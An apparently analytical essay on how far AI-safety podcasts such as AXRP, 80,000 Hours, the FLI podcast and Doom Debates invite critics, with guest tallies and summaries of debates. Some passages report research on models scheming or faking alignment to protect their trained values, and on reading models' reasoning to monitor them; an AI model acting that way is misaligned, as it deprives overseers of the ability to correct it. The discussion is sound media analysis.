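Doom Debates hosted three clear opponents in 12 weeks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants to build AGI "even faster", according to his episode's title. The guest known online as @lumpenspace, whom Shapira calls a prominent accelerationist in *Doom Debates!*, gives humanity a 30 percent chance of being superseded by superintelligence and is "fine with it". The exercise scientist Mike Israetel debated whether AI will kill everyone or make everything awesome. The title doesn't specify who took which side, but Shapira's side is well known, so Israetel counts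 as a skeptic.

Two more guests came to criticize the safety movement. In Shapira's summary, the engineer John Alioto argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky's words were violent rhetoric that had helped cause an attack on the property of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Steven Balik had debated the same charge two days earlier. Both are in the unclear column because they objected to how people talk, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could make the same objection.

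The three ethics researchers all appeared on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. According to the institute's descriptions, Claire Boine discussed how the makers of AI companion apps use design and pricing to foster dependence, Michael Toscano argued that the technology should answer to families and to children's development, and Zak Stein explained how humanlike AI can exploit the way people form attachments. Their topics fit the category, but none of the three descriptions includes an objection to the focus on extinction. A regular listener therefore learned about other harms but may never have heard anyone call extinction a distraction from them.

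AXRP's two dissenters both want to give AI systems legal rights. Filan summarizes Guive Assadi's argument that if AIs own property, they will come to rely on the property system and won't kill or rob humans, since doing so would undermine it. The interview covers how Assadi thinks an existential catastrophe could happen, so he seems to accept that one is possible. Filan summarizes the legal scholar Peter Salib as arguing that letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk of their attacking humanity.

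Assadi is also an example of why the rules don't take employers into account. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which Filan (2026) introduced in *48* as a company that sells training environments to the leading AI labs. Someone who judged him by his job could call him an accelerationist, but his published argument is about preventing AIs from killing people.

80,000 Hours published five interviews with dissenters. One, with Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, was titled as an explanation of where he disagrees with "doomers". Dean Ball, who opposes regulating AI for now, might just as well count as an accelerationist, though opposing new rules is not the same as wanting AI to go faster. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, argued that AI probably won't let one country destroy all of another's nuclear weapons at once.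 According to 80,000 Hours, they still think AI could greatly increase nuclear danger by encouraging arms races and forcing leaders to respond too quickly.

Toby Ord counts as a dissenter because a listener commenting on *Changes to the 80k podcast* praised his 2025 episode for "dumping cold water" on the usual forecasts of AI progress.

Max Harms, the fifth, disagrees in the opposite direction. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and regards the thesis of two colleagues' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as common sense. He would train AI only to defer to its human operators and accept being shut down, rather than follow the usual plan of giving it good values. 80,000 Hours noted that no AI company is working on this. Dissent within the AI safety community can therefore mean more alarm as well as less. Harms's solution also conflicts with Assadi's, since an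 AI that wants nothing for itself has little use for property. These are serious disagreements, but Harms and Assadi are both arguing about how to prevent something a skeptic doesn't expect.

### When internal dissenters count as disagreement

| Show | Skeptics, ethics researchers and accelerationists | The same, plus internal dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| AXRP | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
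| Future of Life Institute Podcast | 3 of 9 (33%) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Doom Debates | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |

On 80,000 Hours, one interview in six brought some disagreement if internal dissenters are counted, and none did if they aren't. Among the 12 interviews where the guest's view is clear, five were with dissenters. That share is probably too high, because people who write titles are more likely to mention an unusual view than a common one. Shah's title, for example, mentions his disagreement with "doomers".

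With numbers this small, individual classification decisions also affect the results. Moving Harms, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, into the worried column would reduce the 80,000 Hours figure from five to three. If Ball counted as an accelerationist, the show would have one outside critic in 30. On Doom Debates, counting Alioto and Balik as critics would raise the share from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12.

Finding no critics in 30 interviews also doesn't prove that a podcast never invites them. If a host booked critics at random for one in ten interviews on average, a run of 30 without one would happen about 4 percent of the time. At one in twenty, it would happen about 21 percent of the time. So the AXRP and 80,000 Hours figures are hard to reconcile with regular invitations to critics, but they fit occasional ones.

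Older episodes do include a few skeptics. Quintin Pope's AXRP interview was episode 22, well before the sample begins. In his October 2023 debate with Shapira, which Doom Debates reissued in March 2026, he argued that the problem of aligning AI with human wishes was basically already solved, so he would count as a skeptic under these rules. Several earlier guests on 80,000 Hours came close to qualifying. Nate Silver presented his criticisms of effective altruism, the roboticist Ken Goldberg explained why nobody has a robot butler yet, and Vitalik Buterin discussed how to regulate AI if you fear government. But none of their episode titles suggests an argument that AI can't be catastrophic.

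Consistently Candid, a smaller show, did no better than its larger counterparts at inviting skeptics. One of its 19 listed episodes does feature a much sharper critic than theirs, Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian whom the host describes as an outspoken critic of effective altruism and the AI safety movement. Another guest, the forecaster Nathan Young, is a "tentative AI optimist" who puts the chance of doom at 2 to 9 percent. He still thinks the danger is large enough to plan for, and would count as an internal dissenter.

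Guests can change categories too. Noah Smith, an economist with a popular newsletter, returned to Doom Debates in March 2026 to say that his estimate of the chance of doom had risen tenfold. He counts as worried in the table, but he might have counted as a skeptic on his previous visit.

### Critics described but absent

A show can cover objections without inviting critics. In April 2026, Rob Wiblin recorded a solo episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast about the accusation that Anthropic and its supporters were hypocritical, naive and undemocratic. He considered all three charges "mediocre arguments dressed up as hard truths", though he thought the naivety charge was at least interesting. Another episode that month discussed a statistic behind the claim that AI doesn't work. A third, in February, included five reasons why "the radical pessimists" about AI progress are still wrong.

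In each case Wiblin, the host, chose, stated and answered the objections himself. He may have been right every time, but a skeptic in the studio could have said that he had picked the weak version of an argument or that his answer missed the point.

Other shows do something similar with guests. The Future of Life Institute Podcast has interviewed the forecaster Peter Wildeford on why AI is neither a bubble nor "a normal technology", but none of the other eight guests in the sample came to defend the view that it is a normal technology. When Eli Lifland came on AXRP to discuss AI 2027, the takeover scenario he helped write, Filan's notes linked to a long critique of its forecasting models by the blogger titotal and to a reply. The interview also covered how people received the scenario. But most of the audience heard the critic's case only through Filan's questions and Lifland's answers.

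Coverage of this kind is better than none because listeners at least learn that the other view exists, which in Nguyen's terms makes a complete epistemic bubble less likely. It doesn't protect them from an echo chamber, because they first hear the objection together with a reason to dismiss it.

### How hosts choose guests

Much of AXRP's guest list follows from Filan's practice of asking researchers how their work might reduce existential risk. Researchers who think there is no such risk have little reason to do such work, so this practice filters out most skeptics without any hostility toward them. It also filters out ethics researchers, since a study of bias in hiring software would rarely bear on extinction.

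Convenience also affects who gets invited. The notes to nine of the 30 interviews link to the Alignment Workshop, run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. Filan recorded at least one of the nine there. A host who wants to record several interviews over a few days will find plenty of willing guests at a safety conference, but few who reject its premise.

In principle, 80,000 Hours invites a wider range of guests, including academics, activists, entrepreneurs and policymakers. When the team advertised for staff in late 2025, the job included coming up with topics the audience needed to hear about, then finding guests to cover them. If the topic is the risk of an AI takeover, most people who have spent years on it will be worried about it. Six of the 30 interviews in the sample were with people who had also been guests on AXRP: Shah, Ajeya Cotra, David Duvenaud, Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt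 and Beth Barnes.

The show's regular listeners can also join an advisory group and receive a short form a few days after each episode. 80,000 Hours says that the team reads all the responses and uses them in deciding whom to interview. The team asks members to respond only to episodes they would have listened to anyway, so feedback on an interview about AI consciousness, for example, comes from people who already wanted to hear about it. The form is a sensible way to keep regular listeners happy, but most of the people who could explain why an episode put them off had stopped listening before the form arrived.

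In the comments on the 2025 post, however, one regular listener asked for guests who disagree with the hosts. The listener suggested Jeff Hawkins, who founded the AI company Numenta, and the AI researcher Edan Meyer, in addition to François Chollet, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun. Since the famous names might be hard to get, the listener proposed Meyer as a stand-in who could explain Sutton's perspective. The listener also argued that hosts who talk only to people who agree with them lose the ability to persuade anyone else. None of the five had appeared in an interview by June 2, 2026.

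The team had little time to act on this advice, because it often releases interviews long after recording them. It recorded Duvenaud in August 2025 and released the episode in late January 2026. The interviews with Cotra, Harms, Robert Long, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and Rose Hadshar came out in February and March but were recorded between October and December 2025. Only five interviews in the sample came out later, and only Shah's featured a dissenter. The team had also hoped to try debates in the new year, but no episode title from January to June mentions one.

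The Future of Life Institute Podcast seeks researchers, policy experts, philosophers and technologists whom the institute calls world-renowned. According to the institute's *About* page, they discuss both the risks and the opportunities of powerful technologies. The podcast's sampled episodes cover the widest range of subjects, from cancer research to chatbots for children. The institute also campaigns on AI, and in two 2026 episodes allies set out proposals. Andrea Miotti argued for a global ban on superintelligence, and Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, argued for building AI tools instead of replacements for people.

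Shapira leaves guest outreach for Doom Debates to his producer, Ori Nagel, who previously ran social media growth for ControlAI, Miotti's campaign group. Nagel's background doesn't seem to have kept accelerationists away. The pool of people willing to argue on the show may be small, though, since at least three of the 12 guests had appeared before: Smith, Israetel and the safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Shapira has also given listeners more opponents to hear by republishing the Pope debate and a 2023 argument with the accelerationist who calls himself Beff Jezos and several of his allies.

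Guest lists leave out people who declined, so a show with no skeptics may never have invited any, or may have invited several who all said no. Declining can be reasonable. An ethics researcher who thinks that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms might not want to spend an hour on a podcast about extinction, and a famous skeptic with hundreds of requests may simply prefer larger shows. A host could show which happened by publishing how many critics the show had invited and how many had accepted, without naming anyone.

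### A show run by critics

Critics of the safety community also have podcasts. On *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticize what they see as inflated claims about AI, often while a live audience comments. DAIR, the research institute behind the show, advertises "special guests" on the show's page, with topics ranging from machine consciousness to political economy. The question here, the reverse of the one for AXRP, is how often the hosts invite someone who worries about extinction.

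| Recording dates | Episodes | Episodes with guests | Guests | Guests described as worried about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to February 2026 | 25 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| May to November 2026 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The guests included the journalist Naomi Klein on military AI, Petra Molnar on border surveillance, Maggie Harrison Dupré on chatbots as therapists, and Keoni Mahelona on technology for Indigenous languages. Nothing in the titles and descriptions suggests that any of them fear a catastrophe, though some may do so privately. By the strict measure, the critics' show did no better than AXRP or 80,000 Hours. It also had fewer guests, because Bender and Hanna often critique a text without one.

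People who worry about catastrophe appear on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 through their writing. One episode covered a scenario of AGI by 2027, which Bender and Hanna called elaborate science fiction. Another, in August 2026, covered an article by Will MacAskill on whether AI could be conscious. MacAskill had been a guest on 80,000 Hours that April to talk about the character of AI systems. Someone who listened to only one of the two shows would know him either as a thoughtful guest or as an example of hype.

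The hosts don't claim to offer a debate. In *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped*, Hanna, Muldowney and Bender (2025) thanked listeners for joining them on a "journey of ridicule as praxis", and the notes for a November 2026 episode refer to "'AI safety' grifters". Someone who has heard the safety community described that way has a reason to distrust its members before hearing them, as in an echo chamber. The description could still be fair in particular cases, but counting guests won't show whether it is.

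Bender does argue with people who disagree with her in other settings. Notes for a September 2026 episode mention her debate with the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck. Safety hosts do this too, and Shapira has made his case on Robert Wright's podcast and at a symposium run by the journalist Claire Berlinski. A host's guest list can therefore be a poor guide to how much disagreement the host faces, though it is a better guide to what the regular audience hears.

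One critical show can't represent all critics of AI safety, and not all of them share its hosts' taste for ridicule. But the comparison makes it harder to argue that one-sided guest lists are a special fault of the safety community, since people who make a podcast about a cause tend to invite people who share it.

### What balance would mean

AXRP would be worse at what it does if it invited equal numbers of believers and skeptics. Its listeners want to know whether a method works, so they benefit from hearing people who understand the method and doubt it. The topics listed for Filan's interview with Evan Hubinger, who trains models to misbehave so that he can study them, include whether those models properly represent the deception he is worried about. Someone who denied that AI could ever deceive anyone would add little to that conversation.

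A research show can still be unbalanced by its own standard. Pope did technical work on the problem and concluded that it is mostly solved, and he fit Filan's criterion. From spring 2024 on, AXRP interviewed no guest identifiable as having reached a similar conclusion. A fair test for Filan would be whether the strongest published technical objections to his guests' assumptions have had an author on the show. Ethics researchers would need to appear only if their findings bear on the risk he studies.

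The right mix of guests is harder to determine for a show that addresses the public. A host could follow expert opinion. If the guests on 80,000 Hours had matched the 2025 survey that a critic of the AI 2027 video cited, about three in four of those who discussed the path to AGI would have shared Ord's doubt that existing approaches lead there. A host who followed public opinion would invite mostly guests who don't see a high risk of extinction, since only a third of Americans do. Either rule would make a guest's opinion the main reason for an invitation, when it is often better to invite whoever knows most.

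Nguyen's example of the Paleo diet suggests a more modest standard than equal numbers. Once a host has chosen guests who share a belief, one well-informed guest who rejects it adds far more to a listener's evidence than another who affirms it. A show with 30 interviews a year could teach its listeners more by replacing two or three guests with well-informed people who disagree.

Even that would help regular listeners much more than newcomers. Someone who picks ten of the 30 interviews in the 80,000 Hours sample at random has about an 89 percent chance of hearing at least one internal dissenter, compared with 17 percent for someone who picks one. The sample includes no skeptics. If three of the 30 interviews had been with skeptics, a newcomer trying a single interview would still have had only a one in ten chance of hearing one.

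A large share of listeners from outside the community try one episode and leave. They hear both sides of a disagreement only if both are in that episode, so a public show that wants to reach them has to hold debates or interview opponents together. In the four samples, only Doom Debates did this regularly. Five of its 12 interviews were billed as debates, two of them about whether people who warn of doom are calling for violence.

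## How disagreement goes when critics do appear

Inviting a critic doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. A guest can talk for two hours without reaching the strongest part of the case, and a host can raise a good objection and move on before anyone answers it. The same four tests apply to each recorded exchange: whether the guest stated the full case, whether the host challenged it, whether anyone answered the best objection, and whether either side changed a stated view. Two honest people can argue well and still disagree, so a single episode shouldn't be faulted because nobody changed their mind, but a show on which nobody ever concedes anything deserves some suspicion.

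### Rohin Shah and the default outcome

Wiblin introduced Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, as someone who disagrees with most people in his field. Most of them expect AI to develop disastrously wrong goals unless people work very hard to prevent it. Shah considers this plausible enough to have built his career on preventing it, but he finds the arguments only suggestive, and none of them makes him expect it.

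Shah argued that an AI that deceives its makers as part of a long plan needs a goal that lasts as long as the plan. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. When Shah recorded the interview in December 2025, those tasks lasted a week at most. He said the natural prediction is that models learn to seek quick rewards rather than develop ambitions spanning years. He had also looked into the known cases of models lying and scheming, and he thought most of them didn't resemble a competent AI pursuing a large goal of its own. In one experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a model tried to protect its trained values from modification, which Shah thinks is arguably what Anthropic had trained it to do.

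The two men discussed the best objection, which is that the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Shah accepts that there is some risk when AIs first become powerful enough to take over, because behavior learned in one situation may not carry over to another. He replied that researchers can already practice the underlying skills, such as overseeing systems that outperform their overseers and working out what happens inside them. That answers part of the objection, since practice should improve the methods, but it can't show that a model that behaves well while unable to seize control would still behave well once it could.

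Shah had said that building Gemini, Google's main AI model, means satisfying perhaps a hundred constraints at once, so a change meant to improve safety can upset something unrelated. Wiblin also pressed him on whether this meant the company would struggle to respond quickly to a new danger. "To some extent, yes," Shah answered. He said filters outside the model are easier to change, though they can't solve every problem. Wiblin then asked whether a new model might be far more capable or far more "evil" than the last. Shah thought a sudden jump in ability was unlikely, but he said that a model's tendency to misbehave can shift a lot between versions, so a company that relies on good behavior has to test for it before release. Elsewhere in the interview he argued that the safety community puts too much weight on such tests, so this answer qualifies his own view.

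Shah had two hours and 48 minutes, enough to make his full case, and the host challenged him with informed objections. At the end, he still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. They also discussed what would change his mind. Hosts rarely ask guests this, and the answer helps listeners know what evidence to look for later.

### Guive Assadi and the missing accelerationist

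Guive Assadi, whose employer sells training environments to leading AI labs, is probably the closest AXRP has come to interviewing an accelerationist. But he came on to defend a blog post on giving AIs property rights, not to argue for faster AI development, so the interview mainly shows how Filan handles an argument that many of his listeners would find strange.

Assadi would give rights to future AIs with consistent goals, but not to current models. These AIs could earn wages, refuse work, sign contracts, and own land, stocks and bonds. Humans could own anything except the AIs. Peter Salib, an earlier guest with a similar proposal, expected AIs to go on hiring people for jobs such as maintaining data centers. In Assadi's version, the AIs would leave people alone even if people did no work and lived on income from their property.

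His main example was Alaska. Its property is worth something like a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states have the votes to amend the Constitution and take it. Assadi thinks they don't because people elsewhere would realize they might be next and have less reason to work. He also cited Soviet Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output then fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

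Filan objected that property rights are beneficial because they lead the people who hold them to do useful work. If humans in 2100 produce nothing, AIs lose little by robbing them. An American can also imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but a far more capable AI has less reason to imagine itself in a human's position.

Assadi first pointed out that weak groups can make conquest expensive, as insurgents often do. Filan strengthened the point by saying that the more valuable things AIs own, the more there is for humans to destroy, but then countered that AIs might be much better at security. Assadi preferred not to rely on the point and moved to a stronger one. He argued that if there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last, and the AIs rob the useless humans, the least capable generation will see that it could be next.

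Filan replied that the AIs could draw a clear line between those who do something useful and those who do nothing. Assadi answered that the A generation will one day be useless too but will still own what it has saved, and that a rule letting the productive take the property of the unproductive is bad for anyone who expects to become obsolete. Filan then pointed out that this answer assumes AI progress continues after humans fall behind, so that every AI has reason to fear the next generation. Assadi suggested that AIs might instead want to retire, but he called this speculative and agreed that a company building a worker would prefer one that didn't.

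Assadi then asked why humans couldn't avoid obsolescence through upgrades if AIs could. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can record their training data and inspect their neurons, though he admitted that this was "not a knockdown argument". Assadi asked whether a digital copy of a human mind would count as human. Filan said it would, and Assadi pointed out that such a copy should be about as easy to modify as an AI.

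This exchange does well on the first three tests. Assadi stated his case fully, Filan found its weakest point within minutes, and both of them could name the key assumption in Assadi's answer. Neither abandoned his main position in this part of the conversation, but Assadi had already made one concession. His post had originally called property rights the best way to reduce the risk of a violent uprising, and he removed that claim after a reader complained that he hadn't compared them with other methods. When Filan brought this up, Assadi called the complaint fair.

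An actual accelerationist would have asked instead whether caution does more harm than good. Doom Debates has aired that kind of argument. Shapira's debate with Beff Jezos and his allies lasts well over three hours, with chapters on the limits of prediction, on whether algorithms or hardware hold AI back, and on how hard it would be to build an off switch. The last chapter listed is titled "Why Liron is 'e/acc at Heart'", where "e/acc" is short for effective accelerationism. Someone who likes technology and dislikes regulation might listen longer to a host who claims some sympathy with that outlook. But the recording dates from 2023, and a debate that long will mostly hold people who already follow the dispute.

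### Skeptics on Doom Debates

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, appeared on Doom Debates in March 2026. He thinks AI threatens people's jobs, and the meaning they find in work, but not their lives. Shapira gave him time to set out this view, with about 15 minutes of the 67-minute episode on purpose and the future of jobs. Shapira also pressed him on extinction for about 13 minutes, covering two ways in which everyone might die. One involves a mad scientist and the other a "country of geniuses in a data center", a popular phrase for a very large number of highly capable AIs. Judging by the episode's title, in which AI spares our lives, Vardi didn't concede the point.

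The most awkward fact about Vardi's position is that he signed the 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it gets only about two minutes near the end. He might have had a good reason, since someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it. But the signature makes him an unusual skeptic, because people who reject the whole subject, as many ethics researchers do, would not have signed.

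The economist Robin Hanson is a clearer case. In 2008 he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to spread through the whole economy, with no one project far ahead. When he and Shapira debated the same question for two hours in 2024, Shapira put the chance of doom at about 50 percent and Hanson put it below 1 percent. Shapira wrote afterwards that they had clarified some of the points their disagreement depended on, "though by no means all", which suggests he was not trying to give his audience an easy win.

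Some conversations don't get as far as the substance. The engineer John Alioto came on the podcast to argue that Yudkowsky's rhetoric was violent. In the clip that opens the episode, Shapira says that he supports an international treaty with enforcement "up to and including airstrikes" and doesn't regard this as calling for violence. Alioto replies that Shapira is misstating Yudkowsky's position. Shapira was defending his own policy and Alioto his reading of Yudkowsky's words, so an answer to one would not settle the other. Shapira's last question, about whether believing that doom is likely implies violence, is much closer to the central dispute, but he asked it 56 minutes into an hour-long episode.

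Changes of mind are rare. On another podcast, The Bayesian Conspiracy, Shapira discussed why his guests never change their minds, with one exception. His clearest example of a convert is Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Doom Debates' *Nobel Prizewinner SWAYED by My AI Doom Argument* (2025), Levitt arrived as an optimist, admitted he hadn't thought of Shapira's counterarguments and updated his beliefs during the conversation.

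This is the host's own account of winning the argument, and it leaves out how much Levitt changed his mind. But if it is roughly right, a famous scientist had never seriously considered the case for catastrophic risk. Hanson, who has been arguing about it since at least 2008, hardly changed his mind. This is what we would expect if people are more likely to change their minds the first time they hear an argument than the tenth, though two guests are far too few to establish that.

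Noah Smith raised his estimate of the chance of doom tenfold between his appearances on the show, so his first debate with Shapira may have had little to do with the change. Shapira, the host, sometimes changes his views too. Doom Debates advertised a listener call-in episode in March 2026 partly by promising that he would update his views, and on The Bayesian Conspiracy he discussed a forecast about unemployment that he had got wrong. Commenting on his old debate with Quintin Pope, who thinks the alignment problem is basically solved, he offered the backhanded concession that Pope made it "slightly less impossible" to imagine a future in which people survive.

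### Ethics researchers and the conversation nobody recorded

None of the larger specialist shows seems to have recorded an exchange in which an ethics researcher argues that the focus on extinction is a mistake and the host defends that focus. The 80,000 Hours guest index, which covers 277 episodes up to July 2026, includes other kinds of critics, among them Hanson, Dean Ball and the journalist Robert Wright, but not Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna or Arvind Narayanan. AXRP's list has none of those four either. The Future of Life Institute has interviewed people about present harms, but apparently not about whether the focus on extinction distracts from them. The closest match may be Émile Torres's appearance on the smaller show Consistently Candid, but Torres attacks the movement's ideas and doesn't research biased software or working conditions.

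The other camp behaves in much the same way. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) commented on a video of a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had held on the existential threat of AI. The panelists included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Listeners could hear a leading advocate of the view the hosts reject, but he couldn't reply. On April Fools' Day, Hanna and Gebru (2024) opened the show by announcing that they had "finally seen the light" and would devote all their resources to stopping AI from replacing humans as the dominant species. Listeners who had never met a safety researcher might take the parody for a fair summary of what safety researchers believe.

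Shah told Wiblin that the tests his company runs before every launch mostly concern present-day harms, such as whether a model will incite violence or help someone write a suicide note, and that bad enough results can stop the launch. An ethics researcher could have started by asking who sets that threshold, who gets to see the results, and why a team with "AGI" in its name should control either.

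Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is more a skeptic than an ethics researcher, and he has argued with a safety insider, though not on a specialist show. He thinks of AI as "normal technology" and said on Mounk's podcast that he expects its effects to unfold over decades, not months. He debated this on Limitless, a technology show, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the AI 2027 scenario. The hosts, Hoffman and Adams, had them discuss how capability relates to power, whether the danger is manageable or existential, and where AI will be by 2030. The Future of Life Institute's podcast covered Narayanan's thesis without him in *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology (with Peter Wildeford)* (2026), where Wildeford and the host discussed how slowly businesses adopt new technology, which is central to Narayanan's case.

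Podcasts outside the safety community have given skeptics more room. The Last Invention's *The AI Skeptics* (2026) interviewed Narayanan, the writer Ed Zitron and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and sorted skeptics into three camps. The first thinks AI is a swindle by the technology industry, the second thinks it is on the wrong technical path, and the third thinks it is powerful but slow to spread. These positions conflict. If AI is a swindle, it isn't powerful, and if language models are a dead end, some other method might still produce AGI. A safety show that invited one skeptic would therefore give listeners only one camp's reasons, and they might think they had heard every objection.

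### How much the field agrees on

A show can only reinforce a consensus if one exists. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how human-level AI would come about, how it might cause disaster and what to do about it. He found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected.

| Question | Experts who leaned toward the standard view | Experts who leaned against it |
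|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI be much like today's language models, with adjustments? | 7 | 4 |
| Is takeover by an AI with the wrong goals a convincing story? | 7, to some degree | 2 |
| Once AI can do AI research, will progress become extremely fast? | 4 | 1 |

The rows don't add up to 17 because not every interview covered every topic, so a missing answer doesn't count as disagreement. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, but everyone he asked already believed to some extent that AI poses an existential risk, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Max Harms work, was available. The sample therefore lacks people who reject the risk and some of the people who are surest of it, so it can show that insiders disagree but not in what proportions.

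They differed most about their own side's mistakes, on which there was no consensus. Some blamed the movement for supporting leading AGI companies and so encouraging a race, and others for campaigning for a pause they considered unhelpful. Several other complaints, such as too much reliance on theoretical argument, too little independent thought, and insularity, sound like those of outside critics.

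Filan himself was one of the 17 experts. At the time, he suspected that AGI would differ from language models about as much as language models differ from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that many people once expected general AI to resemble. He argued that if Google had an endless supply of graduates, it would soon run out of supervisors, and that graduates who existed only as software couldn't build phones or maintain servers. So the host of the most technical specialist show held a version of the doubt that 80,000 Hours listeners later asked to hear from François Chollet and Yann LeCun. At least five of the other experts have been on AXRP: Adam Gleave, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo, Ryan Greenblatt and Adrià Garriga-Alonso.

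Views within the field can also reverse quickly. Shah said that two or three years before his interview with Wiblin, people liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training data so that the models would be better at helping with it. The prevailing opinion is now nearly the opposite. Researchers worry that a model might pick up the character of a malicious AI from such writing, or learn about the safeguards meant to contain it. Shah gave this example to explain why he opposes binding commitments by AI companies. It is also a reason for podcast listeners not to treat agreement among safety researchers on technical matters as settled.

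### Are these only quarrels among insiders?

Critics could accept all of this and still say that the shows only present disagreement among people who share the same basic concern. Shah and Harms are both paid to prevent the same catastrophe, use the same vocabulary and know the same literature. Someone who hears them differ may conclude that reasonable opinion ranges from "likely" to "plausible", and that anyone who calls the question badly posed is not worth hearing. A lively argument can make the absence of such people harder to notice than dull agreement would, because the audience feels it has heard a debate.

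One recent episode illustrates the complaint. In June 2026, Shapira (2026) defended three claims in Berkeley: that godlike AI is coming soon, that nobody will align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would leave the world in a deadly state. The challengers were attendees at LessOnline, a gathering for writers and readers from the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, and the audience voted on when to replace each one. The format was good because opponents could attack each claim separately, but they came from an unusual crowd in which nearly everyone already knew the argument.

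The makers' best reply is that insiders disagree about matters of great consequence, and the record supports them.

| Question | One insider's answer | Another's | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI end up with dangerous goals by default? | Harms: yes | Shah: plausible, but he doesn't expect it | Whether to call for a radical slowdown |
| What should AIs want? | Harms: only to defer to their human operators | Assadi: future AIs with goals of their own should earn wages and own property | Whether AIs are tools or parties to contracts |
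| Could control slip away within weeks? | David Krueger, in the 2023–24 interviews: highly plausible in under a month | Shah: an explosion in AI progress would take years | Whether governments would have time to act |
| How long will a model's written reasoning help people monitor it? | Many researchers: perhaps a year or two | Shah: about four or five years | How far safety plans can rely on reading it |

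80,000 Hours published its interviews with Harms and Shah less than four months apart, so a regular listener heard both. Harms's view implies that Shah's employer is building something that will probably kill people, while Shah's implies that a campaign to halt AI development may waste much of the public attention it wins. Harms reasoned from evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but left them happy to use birth control, and he thinks training gives AI a similar mismatch. Shah reasoned from what training currently rewards. Neither had to answer the other directly, and someone who heard only one interview wouldn't have known how much of it the other guest would have disputed.

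Such episodes are not unusual. *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025) collects clips from past guests, including Cotra on the stories of misaligned AI that she doesn't believe and Holden Karnofsky on why misaligned AI probably won't kill everyone. On a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett, who both worked there, compared when they expect AGI to arrive and questioned the habit of presenting it as a choice between utopia and doom.

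Insiders sometimes get close to the outside critics' position. Shah thinks most AI progress so far resembles the microscope, a tool that makes researchers more productive without changing how fast the economy can grow. He pointed out that chip designers went from drawing circuits by hand to using design software, and no growth explosion followed. Narayanan could have used the same example, but Shah expects AI to stop being a mere tool eventually, once companies can copy systems that come up with ideas as people do.

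The charge of insularity is too strong if it means that the disagreements are trivial or staged, but it holds for two arguments that insiders are badly placed to make. Narayanan argues that institutions and slow adoption will limit what even very capable AI can do. The ethics researchers argue that attention to extinction itself does harm by drawing money and political effort away from people whom AI already hurts. Someone who works full-time on extinction risk can describe this second argument, but is unlikely to make it as well as someone who believes it.

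### Bubble, echo chamber or neither

AXRP and 80,000 Hours look like partial bubbles. Their listeners hear informed people disagree about how to make AI safe and how bad things might get, but almost nobody argue that the subject doesn't deserve this much attention. Most of the missing critics seem to be absent because of how the hosts choose topics, which fits Nguyen's description of a bubble as something that can form by accident.

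Neither show treats its dissenters as an echo chamber would, by teaching its audience in advance to distrust outsiders. Filan improved Assadi's argument before attacking it, and Wiblin let Shah argue at length that much of the safety community is wrong about company commitments. Wiblin's solo episodes, in which he answers absent critics, are weaker evidence of this openness.

Doom Debates isn't a bubble, since critics appear in person and make their own case, but some of its features could turn a listener against them before they speak. The host, Shapira, uses what he calls the Doom Train, a map of the stops at which people "get off" on the way to believing in doom. It helps show where two people disagree, and he used it with Vardi. But it also treats every objection as a stop on the way to the host's conclusion, so a regular viewer may learn to label a critic's argument without weighing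 it. Episode titles can favor either side. One describes a Nobel laureate as "SWAYED", while another puts Vardi's claim that AI will spare our lives in capitals, where anyone scrolling past can see it.

In an echo chamber, by Nguyen's definition, insiders dismiss people merely for being outsiders, but Shapira spends hours arguing with them. His regular viewers may come away with more respect for Hanson's case, or only with a list of the steps in the argument for doom that Hanson rejects.

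## What experiments say about hearing the other side

Audience figures don't show whether regular viewers of Doom Debates end up with more respect for the show's critics or less. People who choose a show already differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the show's effect. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random which volunteers hear a message and which hear a different one or none, then comparing the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference probably comes from the message.

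Nobody seems to have published an experiment on hearing the other side that used an AI safety podcast. Researchers have tested other messages about AI risk, though often without a randomized comparison. They have also run stronger experiments in which people watched or read political media they would normally avoid.

### An hour on extinction at Harvard

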